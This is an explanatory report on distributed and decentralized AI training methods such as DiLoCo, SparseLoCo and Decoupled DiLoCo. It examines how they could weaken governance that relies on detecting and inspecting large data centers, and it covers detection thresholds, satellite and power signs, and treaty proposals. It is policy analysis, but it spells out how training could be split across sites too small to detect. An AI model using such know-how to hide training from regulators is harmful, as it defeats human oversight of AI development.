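# Decentralized low-bandwidth AI training and the monitoring of large data centers

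## What does data-center monitoring look for, and why does it depend on large clusters?

The largest AI models are trained in data centers, industrial buildings where thousands of specialized chips work together on one computation for weeks or months. Many proposals for governing AI build on this fact, because if powerful models can only be trained in such buildings, governments can find the buildings, inspect them and, as a last resort, shut them down. Facility-level monitoring means detecting and overseeing AI training by finding and inspecting these large sites. Researchers have also developed low-communication training, a family of methods that greatly reduce the data chips must exchange. These methods let one operator spread a run over several sites (a distributed run), or let many independent participants pool their machines over the internet (a decentralized run). Both make facility-level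 monitoring harder, because it relies on the chips being close together, as training has usually required.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on its weights, adjustable numbers that run to hundreds of billions or even trillions in the largest models. A training run sets these weights. The chips run the model on a batch of text to predict each next token (a word or part of one), and the software computes the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. Finally, it subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, so w becomes w − ηg, where w is the weights, g is the gradient and η is the step size. A large run repeats this process many thousands of times.

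Developers first train a model on a very large, general body of text, which is called pretraining, and then move on to post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, the same work a finished model does when it answers a user, and it needs less traffic between chips than pretraining does. For reasons like this, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, consider post-training particularly well suited to scattered machines.

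The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), it takes. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A common rule of thumb estimates a run's size as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the unit at 989 trillion FLOP/s. Under its assumptions about real training (faster 8-bit arithmetic, chips running at half their peak speed), one H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a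 figure that recurs in legislation, would then take 12 days on 100,000 H100s, just under four months on 10,000, and more than three years on 1,000.

The usual way to divide such work is data parallelism. The developer loads a full copy of the model, called a replica, onto each of many groups of chips and gives each replica its own share of the data. Each replica computes a gradient from its share. The replicas then exchange and average their gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps them identical. Without the exchange, each replica would be updated only on its own data, and the replicas would soon become different models. Ordinary training prevents this by synchronizing them at every step.

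The gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so for a modest model of 10 billion weights, at two bytes per entry, it takes up 20 gigabytes. A data-center link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) carries it in 1.6 seconds, while a home connection a thousand times slower needs about 27 minutes. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers take less than two days on the data-center link and five years on the home connection. Large models also don't fit in the memory of a single chip (80 gigabytes on an H100), so developers split the model itself between chips, which adds traffic within every step. So it makes sense to put all the chips in one place and pay for very fast wiring between them.

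### Why governments would look at computing power at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its hardware. AI's three technical inputs are data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Data and algorithms are easy to copy and cannot be recalled once published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

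Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues draw four advantages from that. A chip is excludable: whoever holds it can keep others off it, and while one user occupies it no one else can. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. It comes from very few suppliers. ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. Finally, large collections of chips are detectable, and this is the property on which facility-level monitoring stands or falls. (The short list of suppliers matters more to a different approach, registries that follow each chip from the factory.)

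Monitoring large data centers is useful only if compute matters a great deal to what a model can do, and the historical record suggests it does. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger, more conspicuous clusters. Proponents of monitoring acknowledge that it can miss some dangerous systems, because a small specialized model, for military use for instance, can be dangerous without needing a large site.

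### The signs of a large site

Electricity use is the most obvious sign of a large cluster. An eight-chip H100 system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues use as an example needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts, the consumption of some 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few buildings draw that much power, and one estimate counts only about 140 data centers worldwide above 100 megawatts in 2023. Such a site also leaves records, because its grid connection takes a long negotiation with the utility and its construction, which can cost up to several billion dollars, needs permits.

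A data center turns practically all of its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat sits outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what cooling equipment sites of different sizes need. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, yet it needs arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 3% of those at or below that size, so a small building with a large cooling plant stands out. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site of 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary-looking air-conditioning units.

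Utility records can also help identify data centers. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, whereas a data center's load is high and flat around the clock. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have high, flat loads, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A flat 10-megawatt load is therefore a reason to look more closely at a building, but it doesn't prove that the building is a data center.

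The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalog sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large, visible facilities, so this share is a poor guide to what a determined search would miss. A satellite-image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer provides better evidence. It recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Largely because of this result, Koopmanschap and Barten take about 10,000 H100-equivalents as the point where detection begins to fail. But four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies presumably do better than one researcher with public images. Detection is known to work at that size, but smaller sites may also be detectable.

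Scher and colleagues reach a similar view by judgment. They consider sites of 100,000 chips easy to find and sites of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They find the case of 1,000 chips unclear, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. All these estimates are for sites that nobody is hiding. An operator could build underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

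The same data center can train a new model, serve an old one to customers or run ordinary business software, so finding the building doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. To tell these uses apart, a regulator needs reports from the owner or access to the site. Legal thresholds can determine when the owner must provide either.

### Training thresholds and cluster thresholds

Rules on compute use two kinds of threshold. A training threshold is a total of training FLOP above which a rule applies to a model. A cluster threshold is an amount of computing power at one site above which the owner must register or report the site. A developer can stay below a cluster threshold and still cross a training threshold by running a smaller site for longer. Only the developer knows directly how many operations went into a model, but an outsider can estimate a building's computing capacity and use it to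 check whether the developer's count is plausible.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set reporting thresholds for both training runs and computing clusters. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order defined a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", linked at over 100 Gbit/s and capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

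The European Union's AI Act sets only a training threshold. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities, and therefore as posing "systemic risk", if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can amend the threshold, but in April Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

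California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and likewise has no cluster threshold.

| Rule | Training threshold | Cluster threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Reporting above 10^26 FLOP | Reporting above 10^20 operations per second at one site (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
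| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | None | In force; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Duties for developers above 10^26 FLOP | None | In force since January 2026 |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | Registration and monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |

The two laws in force both rely on the developer's own count of FLOP, and the one legal duty to report sites ended when the US order did. Full facility-level monitoring exists mainly in proposals for international agreements.

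The most detailed of these comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction and wants to halt its development. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, the latter mainly to prevent large modifications of existing models. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, use only approved methods, and obtain written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The ban would immediately rule out training at a scale already in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

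Every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days to locate and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so someone with an unregistered cluster could train a small model but would find it impractical to train one of the forbidden size. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters this small will be hard.

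They set the limit so low because they expect dangerous capabilities to require less compute over time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a 10^24 FLOP run would match today's 10^26 FLOP run in a little over four years. Their treaty also restricts research into algorithms for this reason. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other draft agreements with much higher limits, one with a ban at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. The last two also limit processing speed. In one, regulation starts at the equivalent of about 100 H100s and prohibition at about 10,000. In the other, regulation starts at about 1,000 and prohibition at about 100,000.

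### The assumption under test

The search for large sites assumes that a dangerous training run needs a site large enough to be seen. This assumption rests on two claims, that dangerous models take a great deal of compute and that the compute has to be in one place. Low-communication training casts doubt on the second claim. Kryś and colleagues stress that it changes how developers can arrange their chips but does not reduce the number they need.

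Proponents of compute governance anticipated this problem. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that training spread across many data centers might undermine detectability. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) favored tracking chips over searching for secret sites, partly because distributed training would let many data centers act as one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further, calling the assumption "increasingly fragile" and warning that detectability could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

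Large training runs already sometimes span more than one data center. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the sites were. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, applied its cluster threshold to each data center separately, so an operator with ten sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each would not have had to report them under that threshold. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would close this legal loophole by counting chips as one cluster whenever their owners network them to perform a workload together, but an inspector would still have to discover that the chips were working together.

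## How can a training run work over slow internet links?

Ordinary data-parallel training needs fast wiring because the replicas exchange a full gradient after every step. The oldest remedy is to exchange less often. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the repeated small updates described above), each replica trains alone for a number of steps, then the replicas average their weights and continue from the average. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that for convex problems, where the loss has a single basin, local SGD makes as much progress per gradient as ordinary training. For a run of T steps, the number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to about √T, or roughly 300 for 100,000 steps.

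Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the proof does not apply. Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one, and replicas drift further apart the longer they train alone. Most experiments therefore synchronized replicas at least every 20 steps, according to *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), and a 2021 study of image classifiers concluded that local SGD has problems at scale. The DiLoCo method, short for Distributed Low-Communication, extended the interval to 500 steps on language models.

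### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo has two levels of training. Each replica makes many inner steps alone, and a rarer outer step then combines all the replicas. With k replicas and H inner steps per round, a round goes as follows:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, θ_old.
2. Each replica i makes H inner steps on its own share of the data and ends with its own weights, θᵢ. It uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and sets the size of each update from them.
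3. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient, the old weights minus the new ones: Δᵢ = θ_old − θᵢ.
4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k.
5. The outer step updates the shared weights with Nesterov momentum. It first updates a running total, m ← βm + Δ, and then sets θ_new = θ_old − α(Δ + βm).

The replicas communicate only in step 4. The momentum m carries the direction of earlier rounds into the current one, so movements that recur across rounds build up and accidental ones tend to cancel. Douillard and colleagues found that α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 worked best.

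If a weight starts the first round at 1.00 and four replicas move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.96, the pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04. Their average is 0.07. Because m starts at zero, it becomes 0.07. The outer step then subtracts 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07), or about 0.093, so the new shared weight is about 0.907. Plain averaging would have given 0.93, so the outer step moves the weight further in the direction the replicas agree on. With α = 1 and β = 0, the method reduces to plain averaging.

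### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on language models of 60, 150 and 400 million weights, about a thousandth the size of the leading models of the time. In the main experiment they trained a 150-million-weight model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, copied it to eight workers and ran 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data-parallel training with the same number of steps and total compute reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often.

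DiLoCo used its compute less efficiently than a third run, which put the same amount into eight times as many ordinary steps, one after another. That run lowered perplexity to 14.72, but training took eight times as long, while DiLoCo finished much sooner. Adding workers beyond eight also brought diminishing returns. With 64 workers, which together processed eight times as much data, perplexity only fell to 14.96.

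The method still worked well under harsher conditions, at least at this size. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps made perplexity only 2.9% worse than synchronizing every 50. Randomly discarding half of all the pseudo-gradients made it 2.1% worse. Starting from random weights, without the 24,000 ordinary steps, raised perplexity by about 0.1 points.

The 2023 version still had practical weaknesses. No worker could continue until all of them had completed the same number of steps, so faster workers had to wait for the slowest. The workers exchanged data rarely, but each time they had to send the entire model at once while their chips sat idle.

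### A worked example on a home connection

At full 32-bit precision, each entry in a gradient takes four bytes, so one gradient for the same model with 10 billion weights is 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits. A connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) needs 3,200 seconds, about 53 minutes, to send it once in one direction. DiLoCo with H = 100 makes 99 out of every 100 transfers unnecessary, but each remaining transfer takes just as long, because a pseudo-gradient has as many entries as a gradient. Quantization, which means storing each number in fewer bits, then reduces the size of each remaining transfer.

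| What a replica sends | Size of one message | Time to send at 100 Mbit/s | Sending time over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit gradient at every step | 40 GB | 53 minutes | 10 years |
| 32-bit pseudo-gradient every 100 steps | 40 GB | 53 minutes | 37 days |
| 8-bit pseudo-gradient every 100 steps | 10 GB | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| 4-bit pseudo-gradient every 100 steps | 5 GB | 7 minutes | 5 days |

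Whether nine days of sending is tolerable depends on how fast the replica computes. A large group of chips might finish a training step for such a model in 0.8 seconds, or 100 steps in 80 seconds. It would then wait more than 13 minutes for the 8-bit transfer, leaving it idle for about 90% of the run. A replica with a tenth of the chips would take about 800 seconds to finish the same 100 steps, as long as the transfer, so it would be idle half the time. Slow links are therefore better suited to replicas that compute slowly, and a large site needs a faster connection even with DiLoCo.

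### Sending the model in pieces

In the original DiLoCo, replicas send each other nothing for most of a round, then have to exchange the whole model as quickly as possible. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to spread out and shrink this burst of traffic.

The first change was to divide the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronize each fragment on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, for instance, the replicas would synchronize one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, and the total amount of data sent stays the same, but the largest single message is smaller, by a factor of eight for a model with 24 layers.

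They also let training continue during the transfer. A replica sends its fragment, keeps taking inner steps and applies the combined result τ steps later. By then its own copy of the fragment has changed, so it mixes the two versions, usually in equal parts. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Since delays beyond five steps saved little further time, Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of no more than five.

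Finally, they sent each entry of the pseudo-gradient in four bits, one for the sign and three for the order of magnitude. Each replica converted the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them up, because errors would otherwise accumulate. They found no loss of quality from this in models of up to a billion weights.

In the main test, two replicas trained a model with a billion weights on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary data-parallel training exchanged 4,418 terabytes, while the streaming version exchanged 11, a 400-fold reduction. Exchanging less often accounted for a factor of 100, and sending each number in fewer bits accounted for a factor of four. Both models ended with a loss of 2.45. In a shorter run with four billion weights, the loss was 2.26 for the streaming version and 2.25 for data-parallel training.

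For larger models, Douillard and colleagues simulated only the timing. They calculated the bandwidth that two sites would need between them to keep their chips computing 95% of the time:

| Model size | Computing time per step | Data-parallel | Original DiLoCo | Streaming, overlapped, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.1 s | 222 Gbit/s | 23 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s |
| 10 billion weights | 0.8 s | 268 Gbit/s | 34 Gbit/s | 1.4 Gbit/s |
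| 100 billion weights | 4.9 s | 391 Gbit/s | 49 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s |

Original DiLoCo still needs tens of gigabits per second here because its chips sit idle during each transfer. The link has to deliver the whole model in a small fraction of each round to keep idle time down to 5%. The streaming version sends one fragment of the model at a time while the chips keep computing.

Surprisingly, the larger model can use a slower link. The simulated step time grows faster than the size of a fragment, which leaves more time for each transfer. From the smallest model to the largest, a step becomes 49 times longer but a fragment only about 22 times larger, because the largest model is split into 36 fragments and the smallest into 8. However, the step times depend on how many chips the simulation assigns to each model. An operator who put ten times as many chips at each site would shorten the steps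 and need a correspondingly faster link. The simulation also leaves out the network inside each site, so the figures are only rough estimates.

Streaming DiLoCo's parts seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports using the overlap alone, without fragments, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The run diverged (its loss shot up and did not recover) after about 900 steps, and a run with the 2025 paper's settings diverged after about 500. The paper attributes the failure to the missing fragments, because with fragments only a small part of the model is out of date at any moment and the rest keeps the training stable. It also notes that on a very slow link, an overlap of five steps hides very little of the transfer time, because the transfer takes far longer than five steps.

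### Sending only the largest changes

Even at four bits per entry, a replica sends a value for every weight in the model. Sparsification leaves most entries out. In the usual form, top-k, a replica sends only the k largest entries of each block, together with their positions. Top-k alone could keep omitting small updates to a weight, even if they always go in the same direction. With error feedback, the replica stores everything it did not send in a local buffer and adds it to the next update, so small changes that recur build up until they are large enough to send.

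DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization, uses this idea without making exchanges less frequent. In the version that *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes, each replica adds every new gradient to its own momentum buffer. It splits the buffer into blocks of 64 by 64 entries and applies a discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG image compression, to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns. The replica sends the k strongest patterns and subtracts them from its buffer, so the buffer also serves as the error-feedback store. All replicas combine the same messages and make the same update, so they stay identical rather than drifting apart as they do in DiLoCo.

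Peng and colleagues used DeMo to train a model of about 1.2 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. When each chip sent 16 of the 4,096 entries in each block (k = 16), it sent 55 megabytes per step, compared with 2,417 megabytes for data-parallel training with AdamW. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the DeMo model answered 47% of questions correctly and the AdamW model answered 43% correctly.

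But when a run exchanges data at every step, any network delay can slow it. The amount of data also adds up. Over 100 steps, this DeMo run sent 5.5 gigabytes per chip, whereas a single 4-bit pseudo-gradient for a model of that size is about 0.6 gigabytes.

The first attempts to combine the two approaches, by sending sparse pseudo-gradients at long intervals, failed. Douillard and colleagues tried top-k selection in the 2025 work and found it significantly worse than lowering the precision. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) suspect this is because the outer momentum keeps pushing in the direction of the few large entries that were sent, so these come to dominate later updates.

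SparseLoCo replaces the outer momentum with error feedback. After H inner steps with AdamW, each replica adds its pseudo-gradient to its error-feedback buffer, e ← βe + Δ, with β = 0.95. It selects the largest entries in each block of 4,096, rounds each to one of four values (two bits), and sends them. It then subtracts the sent values from the buffer, and every replica applies the average of all the messages to the shared weights. The buffer holds a decaying sum of past pseudo-gradients, so it is nearly a momentum term.

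Sarfi and colleagues supported this explanation with a separate experiment on DiLoCo. Removing the outer momentum raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. When each replica instead kept its own momentum and repeatedly deleted the largest 25% of the momentum's entries, as error feedback would, the loss stayed at 2.76.

They then compared the methods by training a model of 512 million weights on 10 billion tokens, using eight replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronized every 15 steps. Each total below is the size of a message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

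| Method | Exchanges | Size of one message | Total sent per replica | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel with AdamW | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of entries | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

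SparseLoCo came within 0.01 of ordinary training while sending almost 900 times less data. DeMo did clearly worse than AdamW in this comparison, although Peng and colleagues had found it at least as good. Each comparison comes from a group with its own method to promote, and the training runs differed in length, so DeMo's effect on quality is uncertain.

If the ratio in the table held for the 10-billion-weight model of the worked example, a message would shrink to about 340 megabytes, which a 100 Mbit/s line sends in 27 seconds. That is probably optimistic, because Sarfi and colleagues found that the best share of entries to send rises with the interval between exchanges, so a run with H = 100 would work best with larger messages than one with H = 15. Each replica also selects different entries, so in a simple implementation every replica downloads the messages of all the others, and this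 traffic grows with the number of replicas. Still, *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using the method to train a model of 72 billion weights over the internet.

### Training without waiting for everyone

The methods described so far all keep the replicas synchronized. If one site loses power or has slower chips, the others wait for it at the next exchange. Failures are frequent in large runs, so these delays matter even to a company with excellent networks. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the waiting. Like the 2023 and 2025 versions of DiLoCo, it comes from Google. Its main purpose is to survive hardware failures, and its bandwidth savings come from Streaming DiLoCo.

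Each replica and the chips that train it form a "learner". In normal operation, the learners communicate only with a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. The model is split into 24 fragments, and each is synchronized every 24 steps (H = 24), so one fragment is due at every step. Its exchange runs in the background over two steps.

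When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported. K was 1 in most experiments. The transfer usually has some time to spare, which the syncer uses as a grace window for more learners to report. It then collects the fragment from every learner that reported, merges their pseudo-gradients, takes the outer step and broadcasts the result. Each learner overwrites its copy of the fragment when the new one arrives. A learner that missed the exchange keeps training and joins a later one. After a long failure, a learner copies the current state from a healthy one to catch up.

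The learners now contribute unequal amounts of work, so the syncer weights each one by the number of tokens it has processed since its last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose one learner made 24 steps of a million tokens each, a second made 24 steps of half a million because half its chips had failed, and a third made only 12 steps of a million. With tokens counted in millions, their weights are 24 × 1 = 24, 12 × 0.5 = 6 and 12 × 1 = 12. The second learner counts for less than the third, although both processed 12 million tokens, because gradients from smaller batches are noisier.

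Decoupled DiLoCo also changed how pseudo-gradients are merged, averaging their lengths and directions separately for most of the model. Pseudo-gradients from different learners are nearly at right angles, so a plain average of M of them is about √M times shorter than each, and the outer step shrinks as learners are added. With 16 learners, separate averaging raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6.

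### How Decoupled DiLoCo performed

To test resilience, the team simulated failures among far more chips than the thousands it actually used. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which means a failure about every 26 seconds with 1.2 million chips. The team measured goodput, the share of available chip time spent on useful training. Goodput was 27% for training that has to stop for each repair and 58% for data-parallel training that can drop failed chips and carry on. With eight learners it was 88%, and with sixteen it was 93%.

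The team replayed these failure patterns while training a real model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Under heavy failures, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training without failures.

Another experiment mixed two types of TPU, Google's own AI chip, in one run. The slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer mostly merged one learner at a time. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%. An operator can therefore combine old and new chips without much loss. The same flexibility lets a run use idle chips. In one test,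 going from four learners to sixteen for part of the run cut training time to 62% of the original.

The bandwidth figures come from a calculation for the 5-billion-weight model at eight sites, with one second of computing per step and chips busy 95% of the time. Data-parallel training needs 198 Gbit/s, Decoupled DiLoCo 3.3 Gbit/s, and a version of Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit pseudo-gradients 0.84 Gbit/s. Four bits seem close to the limit for this design. In a training test with a 2-billion-weight model, 4-bit pseudo-gradients raised the loss by 0.09% and 2-bit ones by 32%. SparseLoCo, however, works with two bits per value, probably because its error feedback adds the rounding errors back in later rounds.

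The most direct evidence on distance is a real run in which Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight learners across the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in a single data center. According to the team, the links between the regions carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which is well within the reach of commercial internet connections. Data-parallel training over the same sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone seriously planning such a run would provide more than the minimum bandwidth. The comparison with the single-site run is more informative, and this objection doesn't apply to it.

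The team reports that Decoupled DiLoCo matches the quality of data-parallel training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. The text scores support this, with 68.0 against 67.8 at the largest size, but the image scores were lower at all three sizes, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. After identical post-training, the 5-billion-weight model scored lower than its data-parallel counterpart on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) and much higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Because these differences go in both directions, they look more like chance than an effect of the method. The results show that the method works across a continent, but the largest of these models is tens of times smaller than the leading ones, so the method's quality at that scale can only be extrapolated.

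### Every site still needs the whole model

DiLoCo, DeMo, SparseLoCo and their variants reduce the traffic between replicas but don't make each replica smaller. Training takes much more memory than running a finished model, because AdamW stores two running averages for each weight alongside the weight itself. At 32-bit precision that makes 12 bytes per weight, or 1.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. This fills the memory of 15 H100s, not counting the intermediate results of each step.

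DiLoCo stores two extra numbers for each weight, its shared value from the last outer step and its outer momentum. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of these in the host computers' ordinary memory, because it needs only one fragment's numbers at a time. In the 2025 paper's example of a 100-billion-weight model, this cuts the extra memory needed on the chips from 66% to 2%.

When a model uses only some of its weights for each token, each replica must still store and synchronize all of them. DeepSeek-V3 activates about 5% of its 671 billion weights at a time, but by the same count its full training state takes about 8 terabytes, the memory of about 100 H100s. Storing numbers at lower precision would reduce these figures, but not enough to fit such a model on a home computer. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold the training state of a model with at most 2 billion weights.

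The smallest possible site is still far smaller than the data centers that satellites can detect. Fifteen H100s would fall just below the 16 that would require registration under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. Such a site would be very slow on its own, so an operator would have to combine a great many of them or build larger ones. Within each site, the chips that share a replica still need fast wiring between them because they exchange data during every step.

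## How can small machines take part in training a large model?

Machines too small to hold a full copy of the model can still take part in training through pipeline parallelism. Each machine stores and updates only its own block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes intermediate results along to other machines. Data centers routinely do this over fast wiring. It is much harder over the internet, because the machines have to exchange data for every batch of text, and a missing stage stops all the others.

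### One batch through the pipeline

Suppose four machines, A to D, each hold eight layers of a 32-layer model. In the forward pass, A turns a text into one vector (a list of numbers) per token, runs its eight layers and sends the resulting vectors, called activations, to B. B and C each run their layers and pass the results on. D runs the last eight layers, predicts each next token and computes the loss.

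The backward pass follows the same route in reverse. D computes the gradient for its own weights and how the loss would change if each number it received from C were slightly larger. It sends this second list, the activation gradient, back to C. C uses it to compute the gradient for its own weights and an activation gradient for B, and so on back to A. Weights and their gradients stay on the machine that holds them, so neighboring machines send each other only one vector per token in each direction.

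The activations are still a lot of data to send. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, gives an example for Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet. For a model with 7.5 billion weights and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the activations for a single text of 4,096 tokens take up 67 megabytes, which take about 5 seconds to send over a 100 Mbit/s connection. If each of the 32 layers is on a different machine, one forward pass takes about three minutes. A good gaming card computes its layer in roughly 0.05 seconds, so it would spend about 99% of its time waiting.

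Machines would sit idle even on a perfect network, because B can't start until A has finished. If only one text is in the pipeline at a time, each of the four machines works a quarter of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. With M microbatches and S stages, the forward pass takes M + S − 1 time slots, and each machine works during M of them. With eight microbatches and four machines, each machine works during 8 of 11 slots, or 73% of the time. More microbatches reduce the share of time spent idle, but they take up more memory.

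Microbatches also let a machine compute one piece of work while it sends another. A transfer adds no training time if it is shorter than the computation it overlaps with. To achieve this, developers can give each machine more computing to do per byte sent, or send fewer bytes.

### Why wider models need less bandwidth

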